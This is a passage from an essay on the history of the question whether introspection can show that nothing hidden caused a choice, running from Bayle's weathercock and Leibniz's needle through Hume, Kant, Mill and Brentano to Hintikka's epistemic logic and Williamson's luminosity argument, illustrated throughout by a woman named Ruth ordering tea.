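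He then asks us to suppose that God has linked every state of the soul to a state of the brain. The soul would still perceive objects, consider ideas, affirm some of them, hesitate, half want something, and at last decide. The outside cause could add any amount of pleasure to the decision, so that the person seemed to be following her own strongest inclinations. She would feel no constraint, because the cause would also produce her desires.

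Bayle's imaginary person deliberates, unlike Spinoza's stone, so Ruth's hesitation between tea and coffee cannot show that her choice originated with her.

Bayle compares this person to a weathercock that does not know there are winds. Something always turns it towards a certain point on the horizon and, at the same time, makes it wish to turn that way. Bayle thinks it would be convinced that it moved itself to satisfy its desires.

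He adds that the wish should come before the movement, if only by a moment, as it would if it were the cause. If the weathercock wanted to turn only after it had started turning, it might suspect that something else was moving it. Hobbes's top might at least have felt the lash, but the weathercock experiences the wind's influence as its own wish.

Bayle considers two hypotheses, that we receive our volitions and that we form them ourselves, and says we would feel the same on either. Feelings alone, however strong, therefore give us no reason to prefer the second, but Bayle does not conclude that the first is true and we are weathercocks.

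All of this assumes that an outside cause could reproduce every feeling that goes with making a choice. A Cartesian could deny this and say that people who really act have an experience the weathercock lacks. But he would then have to say what that experience is and how the weathercock could discover that it was missing.

Bayle says that no purely philosophical reflection could ever make us certain that we cause our own volitions. His thought experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that we cannot settle the matter by appeal to feeling, and it does not rule out other kinds of argument.

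Two Cartesians whom Leibniz discusses, Wittich and Régis, had tried to avoid the difficulty. Wittich defined free will as being inclined towards things without feeling that an outside force determines us. The weathercock is free by that definition, and Leibniz complains that Wittich has made our independence merely apparent. Régis held that we know our freedom by experience and our dependence on God by reason, and that we should keep both beliefs even if we cannot see how they fit together. Leibniz objects that this answers one argument with another for the opposite conclusion, without saying what was wrong with the first. He finds the same way of arguing in Descartes.

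### Leibniz's needle and the causes we don't notice

Leibniz agrees with Bayle that the feeling of freedom proves nothing. "We cannot properly speaking be sensible of our independence," he writes, because we are not always aware of the causes of our decisions, which are often imperceptible. He imagines a magnetic needle that takes pleasure in turning towards the north. It would think it turned independently of any other cause, since it would not notice the tiny movements of magnetic matter that turned it.

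Leibniz thinks that causes we don't perceive constantly affect us. Besides its distinct perceptions, the soul has many confused ones, and innumerable movements inside and outside us contribute to what we do, most of them unnoticed. His everyday example is walking through a door. Something determines which foot goes first, but we hardly ever know what. He remarks that few of us have a slave to call out "the right foot first", as happens in Trimalchio's house in Petronius's Roman satire.

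Leibniz applies the same idea to the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive meadows and has no reason to choose either. He says that the ass would starve if such a case were possible, but that it could never arise in nature. A cut through the middle of the ass would have to divide the universe into matching halves, and even the ass's insides do not match. Something will always incline the ass to one side, whether or not anyone can see what, and he thinks the same is true of people.

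He says that anyone who scrutinises himself will find that some cause or reason has always inclined him towards what he did, although very often we are not aware of it. Self-scrutiny cannot reveal the causes we are unaware of, so his claim rests on the general principle that nothing ever happens without a cause or reason why it happened in that way and not another. He thinks we can see that such reasons exist even when we don't know what they are.

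When Leibniz searches for a cause and finds none, he concludes that he missed one, while Ruth concludes that there was none. Neither conclusion follows from the search alone, because Leibniz also needs the principle that everything has a reason, and Ruth needs the completeness assumption. Leibniz's needle, like Spinoza's stone, illustrates determinism but doesn't prove it.

### Causes within the soul

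After comparing us to the needle, Leibniz adds that in one sense the soul really is independent of all other creatures. He believes that no created thing acts on any other. Each soul produces all its states from its own earlier ones, and God designed souls and bodies from the beginning so that they would always correspond. Leibniz calls this pre-established harmony. He explains it with a comparison borrowed from the theologian Isaac Jacquelot. Someone who knew everything I was going to order a servant to do tomorrow could build an automaton that did each thing at the right moment. I would still give my orders freely, even though the automaton carrying them out would not be free. The body corresponds to the soul's wishes in much the same way.

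On this view, Ruth's friend did not act on Ruth's soul. Ruth's perception of her friend ordering tea, perhaps a confused one, developed from her own earlier states. If it inclined her towards tea without her noticing, it was a hidden cause, and she was wrong to say that nothing beyond her reasons had influenced her. But the cause was her own, so she, and not her friend, was the source of the choice. Leibniz says that everything that happens to the soul depends on it, though not always on its will.

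Leibniz holds that a free act must come from the agent, be done with understanding, and be contingent, meaning that its opposite would involve no contradiction. Our reasons and other inclinations "incline without necessitating". He is not defending libertarian freedom, though, because he also thinks the strongest inclination always prevails, and he readily calls the soul a kind of "spiritual automaton". If he is right, Ruth's choice was both determined in advance and her own.

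Leibniz's grounds for thinking that it was hers come partly from physics, and none of them depend on how choosing feels. Descartes had supposed that the soul could not add motion to the body but could change its direction, as a rider steers a horse without giving it any strength. Leibniz replies that when bodies collide, their overall direction is conserved as well, so the soul could not steer the body without breaking a law of nature. He also cannot see how thought and extended matter could act on each other. Considerations like these lead him to a system in which each substance is the sole cause of its own actions, apart from God's usual co-operation. The system is his answer to Bayle, who claimed that no philosophical reflection could establish such a thing. If it is false, Leibniz cannot fall back on the feeling of independence, since he has already agreed that we would have that feeling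 anyway.

The outside cause in Bayle's example was God, which raises a further difficulty for Leibniz. He rules out influence from other creatures, but he still holds that God created each soul so that it must produce the states it does. God may therefore still seem to be the cause of our choices. Leibniz replies that God did not invent them. Before creating anything, God compared all the possible worlds, including the free choices that people would make in them, and created the best one without altering anything in it. Some readers will feel that Ruth's choice is still not fully hers if God selected the world that contains it. That dispute is about what it takes for a choice to be one's own, and Ruth cannot settle it by examining how she felt when she ordered.

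### Deriving a choice from what one is

Leibniz says that God could always give the cause or reason that led a person to act as he did, though the chain of causes is often too long for us to follow. God can do this even for choices that nobody makes. In a biblical story that Leibniz discusses, David asks whether the people of Keilah would hand him over to Saul if Saul besieged the town. God answers that they would, and David leaves. Leibniz explains that God sees this in the idea of a possible world where the siege takes place. The townspeople could not have learned by introspection what they would do, since they never had to make the choice.

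In the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, written in 1686, Leibniz says that every individual has a complete concept, from which everything that is ever true of that individual follows. God can see a priori in Alexander the Great's complete concept that he will defeat Darius, and whether he will die naturally or by poison. We can learn these things only from history. A complete concept of Ruth would include her ordering tea and every slight perception that inclined her to do so. It would contain much more than Malebranche's clear idea of the soul, which would show her only what souls in general are capable of, not what she in particular would do.

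Leibniz does not think any created mind could grasp such a concept. In the *Theodicy* he says that "the soul would be a Divinity if it had none but distinct perceptions". Even angels and the blessed in heaven have some confused perceptions and, like us, do not always understand their own instincts.

An agent with a priori self-transparency would understand itself so completely that it could derive from what it is each of its choices and everything that contributed to them. It would know there was no further cause the way a geometer knows a triangle has no fourth side. It would also have to know that its understanding of itself was complete. Descartes thought no created mind could know that its understanding of anything was complete unless God revealed it. Logicians have since asked whether a finite agent could have such knowledge without contradiction.

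Ruth can notice more by looking more carefully. Bayle observes that people who have studied the causes of their own actions usually come to doubt that they are free, which suggests that they find causes the rest of us miss. But however many causes Ruth finds, she has not shown that there are no others. Similarly, measuring the angles of a thousand triangles with better and better protractors would give totals closer and closer to 180 degrees, but it would not prove that every triangle must have that total. Theodore gives Aristes much the same warning: "you'll never be enlightened by your own states, however closely you attend to them". If Leibniz is right that innumerable unnoticed perceptions contribute to everything we do, Ruth could discover twenty more and still have innumerable others to find.

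## What consciousness can testify to: from Hume to Brentano, 1739–1894

Leibniz complained that people notice too little through introspection, like his imagined magnetic needle, which is unaware of the matter that turns it. Several later philosophers asked what kinds of fact a person could notice in herself even with perfect attention. Ruth can be conscious of wanting tea, but it is much less clear that she could be conscious of being able to order coffee, or of nothing having determined her order. If nobody can be conscious of facts like these, more careful introspection will not reveal them to her.

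### Hume's spectator

The Scottish philosopher David Hume's explanation of why we feel free depends on his unusual view of necessity. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see the second ball move but never see a power that makes it move. We call the movement necessary because we have watched many such collisions, and our minds now pass from one event to the other without hesitation. For Hume, necessity lies in how firmly an observer infers the effect from the cause. Liberty, in the sense opposed to necessity, is only the lack of that firm inference, "a certain looseness" in passing from one idea to the next.

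People often feel something like this looseness while they act, and they take it as proof that nothing determines their will. Hume calls it a "false sensation or experience" of liberty. Someone watching them seldom feels it. Ruth's friend knows that Ruth sleeps badly and that it is half past four, so she may expect her to ask for tea. Hume says that a spectator who can't predict what a person will do assumes that he could if he knew everything about her situation and temper, including her "most secret springs".

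Hume also explains why testing one's own freedom seems to confirm it. If someone tells Ruth that she could not have ordered coffee, she imagines ordering it, finds this easy, and concludes that she could have done so. If the other person still doubts her, she can order coffee next time. But she will then have a new motive, to prove that she is free, and a spectator who knew about the argument would predict coffee. So her test doesn't show what she could have done on the first afternoon, with the motives she had then.

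That seems right, and it refutes a demonstration that people still find convincing. The spectator is weaker evidence. Hume supports his appeal to the spectator with examples of how reliably we predict one another, such as the prisoner who would rather try to break through the stone walls than persuade his gaoler. But many predictions about people fail, and Hume's belief that a fully informed spectator would never fail goes well beyond these examples. A defender of libertarian freedom can also reject Hume's definition of necessity, because although Ruth's friend is certain that Ruth will not throw her cup at the waiter, it doesn't follow that Ruth is unable to.

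Hume has a better argument in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he asks whether we are conscious of the power by which we move our limbs. When a man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed tries to move it, he is as conscious of a power over it as a healthy man is, until it fails to move. Yet he has no such power. Hume assumes that we cannot be wrong about what we are conscious of, so he concludes that neither man is conscious of any power. Both are conscious of trying, and have learned from experience what usually follows.

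The same reasoning applies to Ruth's feeling that she could have ordered coffee. If she would have the feeling whether or not she had the ability, she is not conscious of the ability. Perhaps, though, the healthy man really is aware of his power, while the paralysed man is in a different state that only seems the same to him. Even then, a person who feels able to move his arm can't tell which state he is in until he tries.

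### Reid's natural conviction

Thomas Reid believed in libertarian freedom and thought that Hume's philosophy led to absurdities, but he agreed with Hume that we are not conscious of our own power. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he says that we are conscious of the mind's operations, such as willing and remembering, but "the power lies behind the scene" and we have to infer it.

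Reid disagrees with Hume about what follows. He holds that we believe in our own active power because of how we are made. We deliberate about an action, promise to do it, or blame ourselves for breaking that promise only if we take the action to be in our power. Reid calls this belief a natural conviction and gives it the same standing as our trust in memory and the senses, which we also can't justify without relying on them. He argues that all our natural faculties have the same maker, so if we declare one of them deceptive, we lose our reason to trust the others. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who denies our freedom.

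Reid's position is easier to defend than Descartes's, because Ruth does not have to claim that she has seen anything. She is entitled to believe that she could have ordered coffee until somebody gives her a good reason not to. Reid also claims much less for introspection. On his account, Ruth already believes that nothing determined her choice before she looks inward, and she would be just as entitled to that belief if she never examined the choice.

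It is also uncertain how much the conviction covers. To deliberate between tea and coffee, Ruth must believe that she will get whichever she asks for and that her thinking will make a difference. A determinist can believe both. Reid thinks we also take ourselves to have power over the determinations of our will, and present-day defenders of felt freedom have argued that this further belief is part of what choosing is like. If Reid is wrong that we believe this, Ruth's natural conviction is compatible with determinism.

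Reid also objects to explaining choices by hidden causes. Leibniz had claimed that something always determines which foot we put through a door first. Reid answers with the example of a man who has to pay a guinea and has two hundred that would serve equally well. The man takes one without difficulty. Reid reports that he does many trifling things every day for which he can find no motive, however carefully he reflects. He says it is arbitrary to suppose that he had a motive he didn't notice, and that this amounts to saying he was convinced by "an argument which never entered into my thought".

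Reid is right that failing to find a motive is no evidence of a secret one. But his joke about the argument works only because he thinks of motives as something like advice, which can't persuade anyone who doesn't hear it. The position of a coin is not advice, and a man may take the guinea nearest his thumb because it is nearest. Even if Reid is right that there are no unconscious motives, the man's choice could still have a hidden cause.

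### Kant on covert motives

Immanuel Kant believed in hidden motives, and he thought that we have an interest in not finding them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, not because it also suits her. At the start of the second section he says that experience can't provide a certain example of such an action. Sometimes we examine ourselves as sharply as we can and find nothing except duty strong enough to have moved us to a good deed, even one that required a great sacrifice. We still can't be certain that the real cause wasn't a secret impulse of self-love.

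Here Kant describes the inference that needs the completeness assumption, and he rejects it for two reasons. Moral worth depends on the inner principle on which someone acts, and nobody can see that principle, including the person herself. We also like to flatter ourselves by claiming a nobler motive than the one we had.

Given the point about flattery, the detection rate in the earlier calculation may well be lower for embarrassing causes than for harmless ones. Suppose Ruth gives up a Saturday to help a colleague move house, and the only motive she finds is that she had promised. A wish to be thought reliable might have been enough on its own, and it is the kind of motive she would rather not find.

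Kant claims only that self-examination can't rule out that self-love is at work. He doesn't claim that it always is, though he does say that when we look closely at people's aims, we keep coming upon the "dear self". He doesn't think this uncertainty undermines morality, because he believes we know what duty requires by reason and not from examples of people doing it.

Kant takes a similar view of freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he imagines a man whose ruler threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against someone honest. The man might not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he must admit that he *could* refuse, because he knows that he ought to. He learns that he is free from knowing his duty, not from observing himself.

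Kant thinks self-observation could not supply it in any case, because inner sense shows us only how we appear to ourselves in time, and everything in time has causes. If we knew all of a person's incentives and circumstances, he says, we could calculate what she will do as surely as we calculate an eclipse. Hume had made a similar claim about a spectator, but Kant adds that the person would still be free, because freedom belongs to what she is in herself, apart from time. Many readers find this hard to understand, let alone believe. They can set it aside and still accept his warning about covert motives, which assumes only that people are sometimes moved by things they would prefer not to see.

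### Schopenhauer's prize essay

A Norwegian learned society offered a prize for an essay on whether the freedom of the human will can be proved from self-consciousness, which is almost exactly the question that Ruth's answer raises. Arthur Schopenhauer won the prize in 1839 with an essay in which he argued that it cannot.

Schopenhauer begins with what people find when they look inward, which is that "I can do what I will". I go left if I want to go left, and right if I want to go right. He accepts this, but points out that it describes how actions depend on the will, while the society had asked what the will depends on. If an ordinary person is asked whether he could also have *willed* the opposite, Schopenhauer expects him to say that of course he could have done the opposite if he had wanted to, which is true but does not answer the question.

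Schopenhauer imagines a man who has finished work at six in the evening. The man tells himself that he could go for a walk, visit the theatre, call on a friend, or even leave the city and never come back. He thinks that all of this is up to him, and that he is just as free in going home to his wife instead. Schopenhauer compares him to water in a calm pond that thinks it could make high waves, rush downhill or boil away into steam, but freely chooses to lie still. Water can do all of these things, but only given a storm, a slope or enough heat. Likewise, the man can go to the theatre only if he has a strong enough motive. He overlooks this condition because he thinks of one possibility at a time and, while thinking of the theatre, feels a little inclined to go.

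Schopenhauer also separates wishing from willing. Ruth can wish for coffee and for tea at the same moment, but she can will only one of them, and he says she learns which one from what she does. If he is right, she cannot even know her own decision in advance through introspection, and it is hard to see how she could discover its causes that way.

Someone who believes in libertarian freedom may object that she finds in herself not only two wishes and then a deed, as Schopenhauer does, but also the fact that it was up to her which wish prevailed. Schopenhauer can only report that he doesn't find this, and his introspection has no more authority than hers. His stronger argument is that a person is conscious of her own desires, feelings and acts of will, but to learn what determines an act of will, she would have to study the other things it depends on.

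By the same argument, introspection can't show that the will *is* determined. Schopenhauer agrees, and he argues for determinism from the principle that every change has a cause rather than from self-consciousness. Following Kant, he thinks we know this principle a priori.

### Mill against Hamilton

Sir William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works, argued that we can conceive of neither freedom, which requires a choice that begins without any cause, nor determinism, which requires a chain of causes going back forever. Yet he thought one of them must be true. He chose freedom because we are conscious of it, either directly or through our consciousness of being under a moral law.

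John Stuart Mill replied in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Being conscious of free will, he says, would have to mean being conscious, before we decide, that we are able to decide either way. He argues that we are conscious of what we do and feel but not of what we are able to do, because "we are conscious of what is, not of what will or can be." We know that we can do something only because we have done it, or something like it, before. This knowledge becomes so familiar that people mistake it for consciousness, but it is a conclusion from experience and has to give way if experience contradicts it.

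On this account, Ruth knows she can order coffee because she has ordered it on other afternoons, when she was less tired or had no early meeting the next day. This experience supports the claim that she orders coffee under some conditions, but it does not show that she could have ordered it under this afternoon's conditions, because the only order she placed under them was for tea.

When Mill looks for a belief that he could have chosen differently, he also finds that he believes he could have chosen the other course *if he had preferred it*, but not that he could have chosen one course while preferring the other. He says that when people imagine having acted otherwise, they always change something that came before, so that they knew something they didn't know or wanted something a little more.

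Hamilton's follower Henry Longueville Mansel had claimed to be conscious of more than this. He said he could act one way today and another tomorrow with all prior conditions exactly the same. Mill answered that he himself would act differently only if his judgment of the circumstances had changed. Each man was reporting what he found in himself, and neither could show that the other had observed himself poorly. When two options are nearly equal, some people seem able to imagine choosing the other one with nothing changed, so Mill was probably wrong to say "always".

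His first argument doesn't depend on that report, but it has a weakness. A person who can swim has that ability even while sitting in an armchair, so one might say the ability is part of "what is". Mill would presumably answer that she can't discover it by attending to herself in the armchair, and this seems correct. She would find the same things in herself if she had forgotten how to swim, or if her leg had gone numb without her noticing.

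Mill was arguing about freedom, but his limit on consciousness also applies to hidden causes. "Nothing else moved me" is a claim about what made a difference to Ruth's choice, not a description of anything she does or feels. It is therefore also a claim about what would have happened if, for example, her friend had ordered coffee. Mill's own method for testing such claims was to compare cases with and without a possible cause, but Ruth has only one case.

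### Brentano on the certainty of inner perception

Mill and Schopenhauer both thought introspection could reveal only so much, but neither had a detailed theory of it. The German philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) had one. He was a former priest who corresponded with Mill and taught Edmund Husserl and Sigmund Freud in Vienna. He trusted inner perception about as much as Descartes had, but denied that it could settle the dispute about the will.

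Brentano's main discussion is in a course of lectures on ethics that he wrote in the winter of 1876 and gave several times until 1894. They appeared after his death as *Grundlegung und Aufbau der Ethik* (1952), and Routledge reissued the English version, *The Foundation and Construction of Ethics*, in 2010. Alfred Kastil revised copies of the manuscript and added passages from his own lectures and from the work of another disciple, Oskar Kraus. Franziska Mayer-Hillebrand then made further additions and turned the result into a book. She marked the additions in the notes, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)* warns that some editions by Brentano's followers are heavily edited and not always reliable, so one should not rely too heavily on the exact wording.

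Brentano thinks inner perception is part of the experience itself, not a second act in which the mind inspects the first. When Ruth tastes her tea, she is aware of tasting it without any extra effort or attention. Brentano calls deliberately attending to an experience inner *observation*. He thinks this is possible only afterwards, from memory, because attending to an experience while it is going on may change it.

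The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what inner perception can be certain about with a sailor who mistakes a cloud on the horizon for land. The sailor is still right about the visual experience he is having. Brentano attributes the mistake to how the sailor interprets what he sees, and similarly distinguishes inner perception from noticing, comparing and classifying what one perceives. A psychologist can feel pain exactly as it is and still misclassify it when he writes about it.

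This gives Ruth less than it seems to, because when she answers her friend's question she is remembering her choice, sorting out what was in it and describing it, and none of that has the certainty of inner perception. Brentano himself thought that a psychologist who relied only on knowledge of his own mind would be open to far-reaching self-deception, and that he needed to check it against biology and against what other people say and do.

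Brentano later divided psychology into two branches. Descriptive psychology draws on inner perception to describe what mental states are like, while genetic psychology needs explanatory methods to show how they come about. Seron (2021) notes in *Franz Brentano's Critique of Free Will* that the question of freedom belongs to the genetic branch because it is about what causes an act of will.

### Six testimonies that prove nothing

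Brentano asks whether the act of will itself is free from necessity, or whether something other than the will makes it what it is. He accepts that people can, within limits, do what they want, that nobody can force a person to will something, and that our choices depend partly on us and not only on outside circumstances.

He lists six things that people have put forward as direct evidence from consciousness that it is free:

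- We could also act differently.
- We act even when our motives for and against are equally strong.
- We act differently in the same situation.
- We often reach a decision only after some time.
- We grow tired when we resist a desire.
- People generally take free will for granted.

He concludes that none of them proves anything, because in each case either the supposed evidence rests on something untenable or the facts are compatible with determinism.

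Brentano's answer to the claim that we could act differently is the most general and goes further than Mill's. "Only concrete facts can be perceived; not possibilities, impossibilities, or necessities," he says in a passage that Seron quotes. A person who wills one thing perceives that she wills it. She would have to infer that she could have willed the opposite, and Brentano asks how that could validly follow from what she did will. He applies the same rule to his own side, the determinists, who can no more perceive that we are unable to do otherwise than their opponents can perceive that we are able to.

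Brentano's treatment of tiredness shows how he handles the rest. Someone on a diet resists a cake, weakens, rests for a while and resists again. Her will seems to be fighting her desires, and so to be something separate from them. Brentano argues that her act of will can't be doing the fighting, because it will exist only once she has decided. Her ability to will can't be doing it either, since an ability is "simply a potentiality" and can't push against anything. He concludes that one of her motives is fighting another, perhaps her wish to be healthy against her wish for cake. On this view, she did feel a struggle but misidentified what was in conflict.

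Another problem with the argument from acting differently in the same situation is that it applies the completeness assumption to a pair of choices. Suppose Ruth orders tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, at the same time and in the same café. To count this as evidence that nothing determined her, she must assume that the two afternoons were alike in every respect that could have affected her. If she slept better on Monday night, or a different friend came on Tuesday, the situations were not the same.

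Brentano holds determinists to the same standard. He distinguishes extreme indeterminism, which says that an act of will has no cause, from moderate indeterminism, which says that motives help to cause it but do not make it necessary. He acknowledges that the experiences determinists appeal to seem compatible with the moderate form. For example, when Ruth feels her worry about sleep moving her towards tea, her feeling does not favour determinism over moderate indeterminism. A determinist will say that the worry made her choose tea, while a moderate indeterminist will say that it inclined her to and that she might still have resisted.

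### Dispositions that nobody perceives

In the lectures, Brentano says that an act of will is the necessary result of the circumstances and of our "intrinsic disposition", which earlier acts of will have largely built up. In later writings that Seron cites, he says that we can't perceive habits and inclinations, but infer them from what we do perceive. Guillaume Fréchette adds, in an abstract published by the University of Graz (2017), that Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* makes mental dispositions the basis of the law of association, by which one idea calls up another.

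So Brentano accepts a kind of hidden cause. If Ruth has a habit of following whoever orders first, she doesn't perceive the habit, even though it helps to explain her order. But he denies that she could perform a mental *act*, such as deciding to copy her friend, without being conscious of it. He complains that some people have replaced unconscious dispositions with unconscious acts that surface only now and then, and he calls this "bad psychology". Seron reads the remark as an objection to Freud.

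For Brentano, as for Descartes, Ruth can be aware of every mental act she performs and still not know why she performed it. This matters in Brentano's account because he thinks dispositions influence all our choices.

He was not troubled by the idea that dispositions settle what we will. He criticised Schopenhauer for treating character as fixed from birth, and argued that we can change our inclinations by practice. He recommended keeping up good manners even when alone, so that they become second nature. If an act of will were independent of a person's inclinations, he argued, she could do nothing to improve her future choices and would be only the "stage" on which they took place. This is a good reason to prefer a will that depends on character, but it isn't evidence that we have one. If practice can change our inclinations, though, some hidden causes of Ruth's choice may be things she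 once practised on purpose and no longer notices.

### Whether anyone can perceive that a choice was necessary

Brentano was nevertheless a firm determinist, and he thought he could prove determinism. He agreed with Hume that the outer senses show us only one event following another, but he believed we perceive causation inwardly, and he gave two examples. When we draw a conclusion, accepting the premises causes us to accept the conclusion. When we will something as a means, willing the end causes us to will the means, as when Ruth wants to avoid coffee because she wants to sleep.

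In such cases, he says, the effect must follow. By definition, a cause's effect occurs when the cause does, so a cause that might fail to produce its effect is a contradiction in terms. He therefore rejects moderate indeterminism, which treats motives as causes that can fail to produce their effects.

Seron points out that it is far from clear why inner perception should support the necessity of causes rather than the indeterminist's belief in alternatives. The difficulty looks worse because Brentano said earlier in the same lectures that nobody can perceive necessities. If that is true, it is hard to see how inner perception can teach us that a conclusion follows necessarily from its premises.

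Brentano could reply that we perceive a concrete fact, one judgment producing another. From this we form the concept of a cause, and when we analyse the concept we see that causes necessitate. On this reading, we understand the necessity, as we understand that triangles have three sides, rather than perceiving it. Seron reports that Brentano did regard his causal principles as true by analysis of concepts drawn from experience, so this is probably close to what he had in mind.

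It avoids the contradiction but doesn't make the proof convincing. An indeterminist can examine the same experiences and form a weaker concept of a cause, as something that contributes to an effect without necessarily ensuring it. Brentano would say that she has analysed the concept wrongly. He can't prove this by appealing to inner perception, because by his own rule she could not have perceived the necessity that she left out.

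The example of inference, which makes necessity seem visible, conflates what follows from a set of statements with what a person actually concludes. If it is after four, and coffee after four keeps Ruth awake, it necessarily follows that coffee now would keep her awake. But Ruth, absorbed in conversation, may believe both premises and still order a coffee without drawing the conclusion. People also sometimes will an end without willing the obvious means, as when someone decides to learn the piano but never decides to practise.

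Brentano could reply that in these cases part of the cause was missing. Besides having the two premises, Ruth has to pay attention and bring them together. When everything required is present, he would say, the conclusion must follow. He may be right, but then the premises were only part of the cause even when she did draw the conclusion, and inner perception does not show her that she has found the rest.

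Brentano says something very similar when he discusses Reid. Reid had held that motives are not causes, because they can move us to act but can't themselves act. Brentano dismisses this as a "mere sophism". If motives push us towards an action, he says, then they are causes of it, working together with other factors. He is surely right, and since causes work together, even perfect perception of one would not show Ruth whether there were others. If she directly perceived her worry about sleep moving her to order tea, she would know that the worry was one cause, but this would not tell her whether her friend's order was another.

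Brentano's case against extreme indeterminism hardly depends on inner perception. He wants to show that nothing could exist without being necessary. In Seron's summary, he starts from the claims that whatever exists is present and changes continuously through time, and that nothing can begin and end at the same instant. He then imagines a white dot on a black table that exists by pure chance. Since nothing makes the dot's existence necessary, it is far more likely to be gone a moment later than to remain. But then it would begin and end at once, which is impossible. Brentano concludes that nothing, including an act of will, exists by pure chance.

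The argument is hard to accept as it stands. Brentano needs the dot to be certain to vanish, but it might not, even if vanishing is very likely. He also assumes that something that exists by chance would have to survive by chance at every moment, but it might begin by chance and then last until something destroyed it. If the argument succeeded, Ruth could know without examining herself that something had determined her order, but not what it was.

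## Logical limits on self-knowledge, 1950 to the present

Brentano's limits come from his view of what humans can perceive in themselves, so a different kind of mind might not have them. Since about 1950, philosophers and logicians have looked for limits that would hold for any agent, even one with perfect memory and unlimited patience. Which of these limits affect Ruth depends on what she would have to achieve.

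### Four conditions for self-transparency

Self-transparency requires an agent to miss nothing that moves it and to know this, but the objections from Descartes's time to Brentano's suggest a fuller version with four conditions:

1. The agent notices every cause at work.
2. The agent reports no cause that was not at work.
3. The agent knows that it meets the first two conditions.
4. No hidden cause steers the agent's check on itself.

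This list is a synthesis, and different authors support different parts of it.

The first condition is the completeness assumption, which Descartes relied on when he inferred that he had no power to keep himself in existence. In *Determinism and Mind*, Kenny shows how hard this condition is to meet by asking how anyone could feel within himself that no law governs his action.

An agent could easily meet the first condition by naming everything around it as a cause. It would never miss a cause, but it would also report causes when there were none. The second condition rules this out. Brentano's dieter fails the second condition because she reports a conflict between her will and her desires when the conflict is between two of her motives.

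Descartes's remark that a created mind might know everything about a thing without being able to know that it did supports the third condition. Cornulier's definition of knowing whether something is so also supports it, since it requires a person to know that she would know.

The fourth condition comes from Bayle's example of a weathercock, in which the wind causes both the movement and the wish to move. If whatever made Ruth choose tea also made her confident that nothing had, her confidence would be worthless as a check. Strictly speaking, this is one way of failing the third condition, but it needs separate treatment because checking again doesn't fix it. A second check is another mental process, which the same cause could also steer. An unnoticed cause can also improve a check, for example if a good night's sleep makes Ruth more attentive.

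### Two afternoons that seem the same

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, shows that Ruth could be perfectly aware of what she knows and what she doesn't and still not meet the third condition.

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of the usual approach in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this approach, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation, or "possible world", that the agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. A hen in the yard always clucks and a dog never barks. Zoe can therefore tell whether there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog, because the yard sounds the same to her either way.

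Two worlds are enough to model Ruth's case. In World 1, her friend's order nudged her towards tea without her noticing. In World 2, it had no effect. In both, she remembers worrying about her sleep, thinking it over and finding no other cause, so she can't tell them apart. Suppose World 2 is the actual one.

1. To know that there was no hidden cause, Ruth would need this to be true in both worlds. It is false in World 1, so she doesn't know it.
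2. To know that there was a hidden cause, she would need that to be true in both worlds. It is false in World 2, so she doesn't know that either.
3. The same reasoning applies if World 1 is actual. So in both worlds, Ruth doesn't know whether there was a hidden cause.
4. Since that is true in both worlds, she knows it.

If *c* stands for "a hidden cause was at work" and *K* for "Ruth knows that", the result is *K*(¬*Kc* ∧ ¬*K*¬*c*). Ruth knows that she doesn't know whether a hidden cause was at work, but knowing this doesn't allow her to rule one out.

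In this model, Ruth always knows what she knows and what she doesn't know, which logicians call positive and negative introspection. According to another introduction with the same title, *Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka accepted the first principle but found the second implausible. Someone who is wrongly convinced that there is no dog in the yard doesn't know that there isn't one, and doesn't realise that she doesn't know. So Ruth has more self-awareness in the model than she is likely to have in reality, but still not enough.

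She needs information that separates the two worlds. We can suppose that in World 2 she has a perfect detector and would have noticed any cause, while in World 1 her detector is faulty. She then meets the first condition in the actual world, but she still can't tell which world she is in, because she can't tell that she meets it. If she *knew* that her detector was perfect, she could rule out World 1 and would know that there had been no hidden cause. Similarly, Zoe could infer from a silent yard that there was no dog if she knew that the dog always barked.

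The Encyclopedia calls this interpretation of knowledge very stringent, since it requires the agent to rule out every possibility of error. People ordinarily ignore far-fetched possibilities, and Ruth may too, but ordering the same drink as a friend is not far-fetched.

### Williamson's cold morning

In the model, Ruth knows how things seem to her. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people don't always know how things seem to them.

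He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it does. Feeling cold looks like a good candidate. In the case that Johnson summarises in *Disjunctive Luminosity* (2021), someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. She attends to how cold she feels all morning, but is never aware of a change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson assumes that feeling cold is luminous and derives a contradiction:

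1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. (This is what luminosity implies, since she is paying attention.)
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. So she knows at dawn that she feels cold, and she still feels cold a millisecond later.
5. By step 2 she knows it then too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that, and so on. If the morning lasts six hours, 21.6 million repetitions take her to noon.
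6. So she feels cold at noon. But at noon she feels hot.

Either step 2 or step 3 must be false, and Williamson rejects step 2. He defends step 3, the "margin for error" premise, with an example. If she stopped feeling cold a millisecond from now, she would still be almost exactly as confident that she feels cold as she is now, and she would be wrong. A belief so close to error is right partly by luck, and Williamson thinks knowledge can't depend on that kind of luck.

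The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, which concludes that a single grain must be a heap because taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Unlike the paradox, step 3 allows for a last moment of feeling cold, and implies only that she doesn't know at that moment that she feels cold. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, describes a sustained attack on step 3 and defends the step against it. Critics say that step 3 follows only if one interprets the luck requirement implausibly or adds assumptions that reintroduce the paradox.

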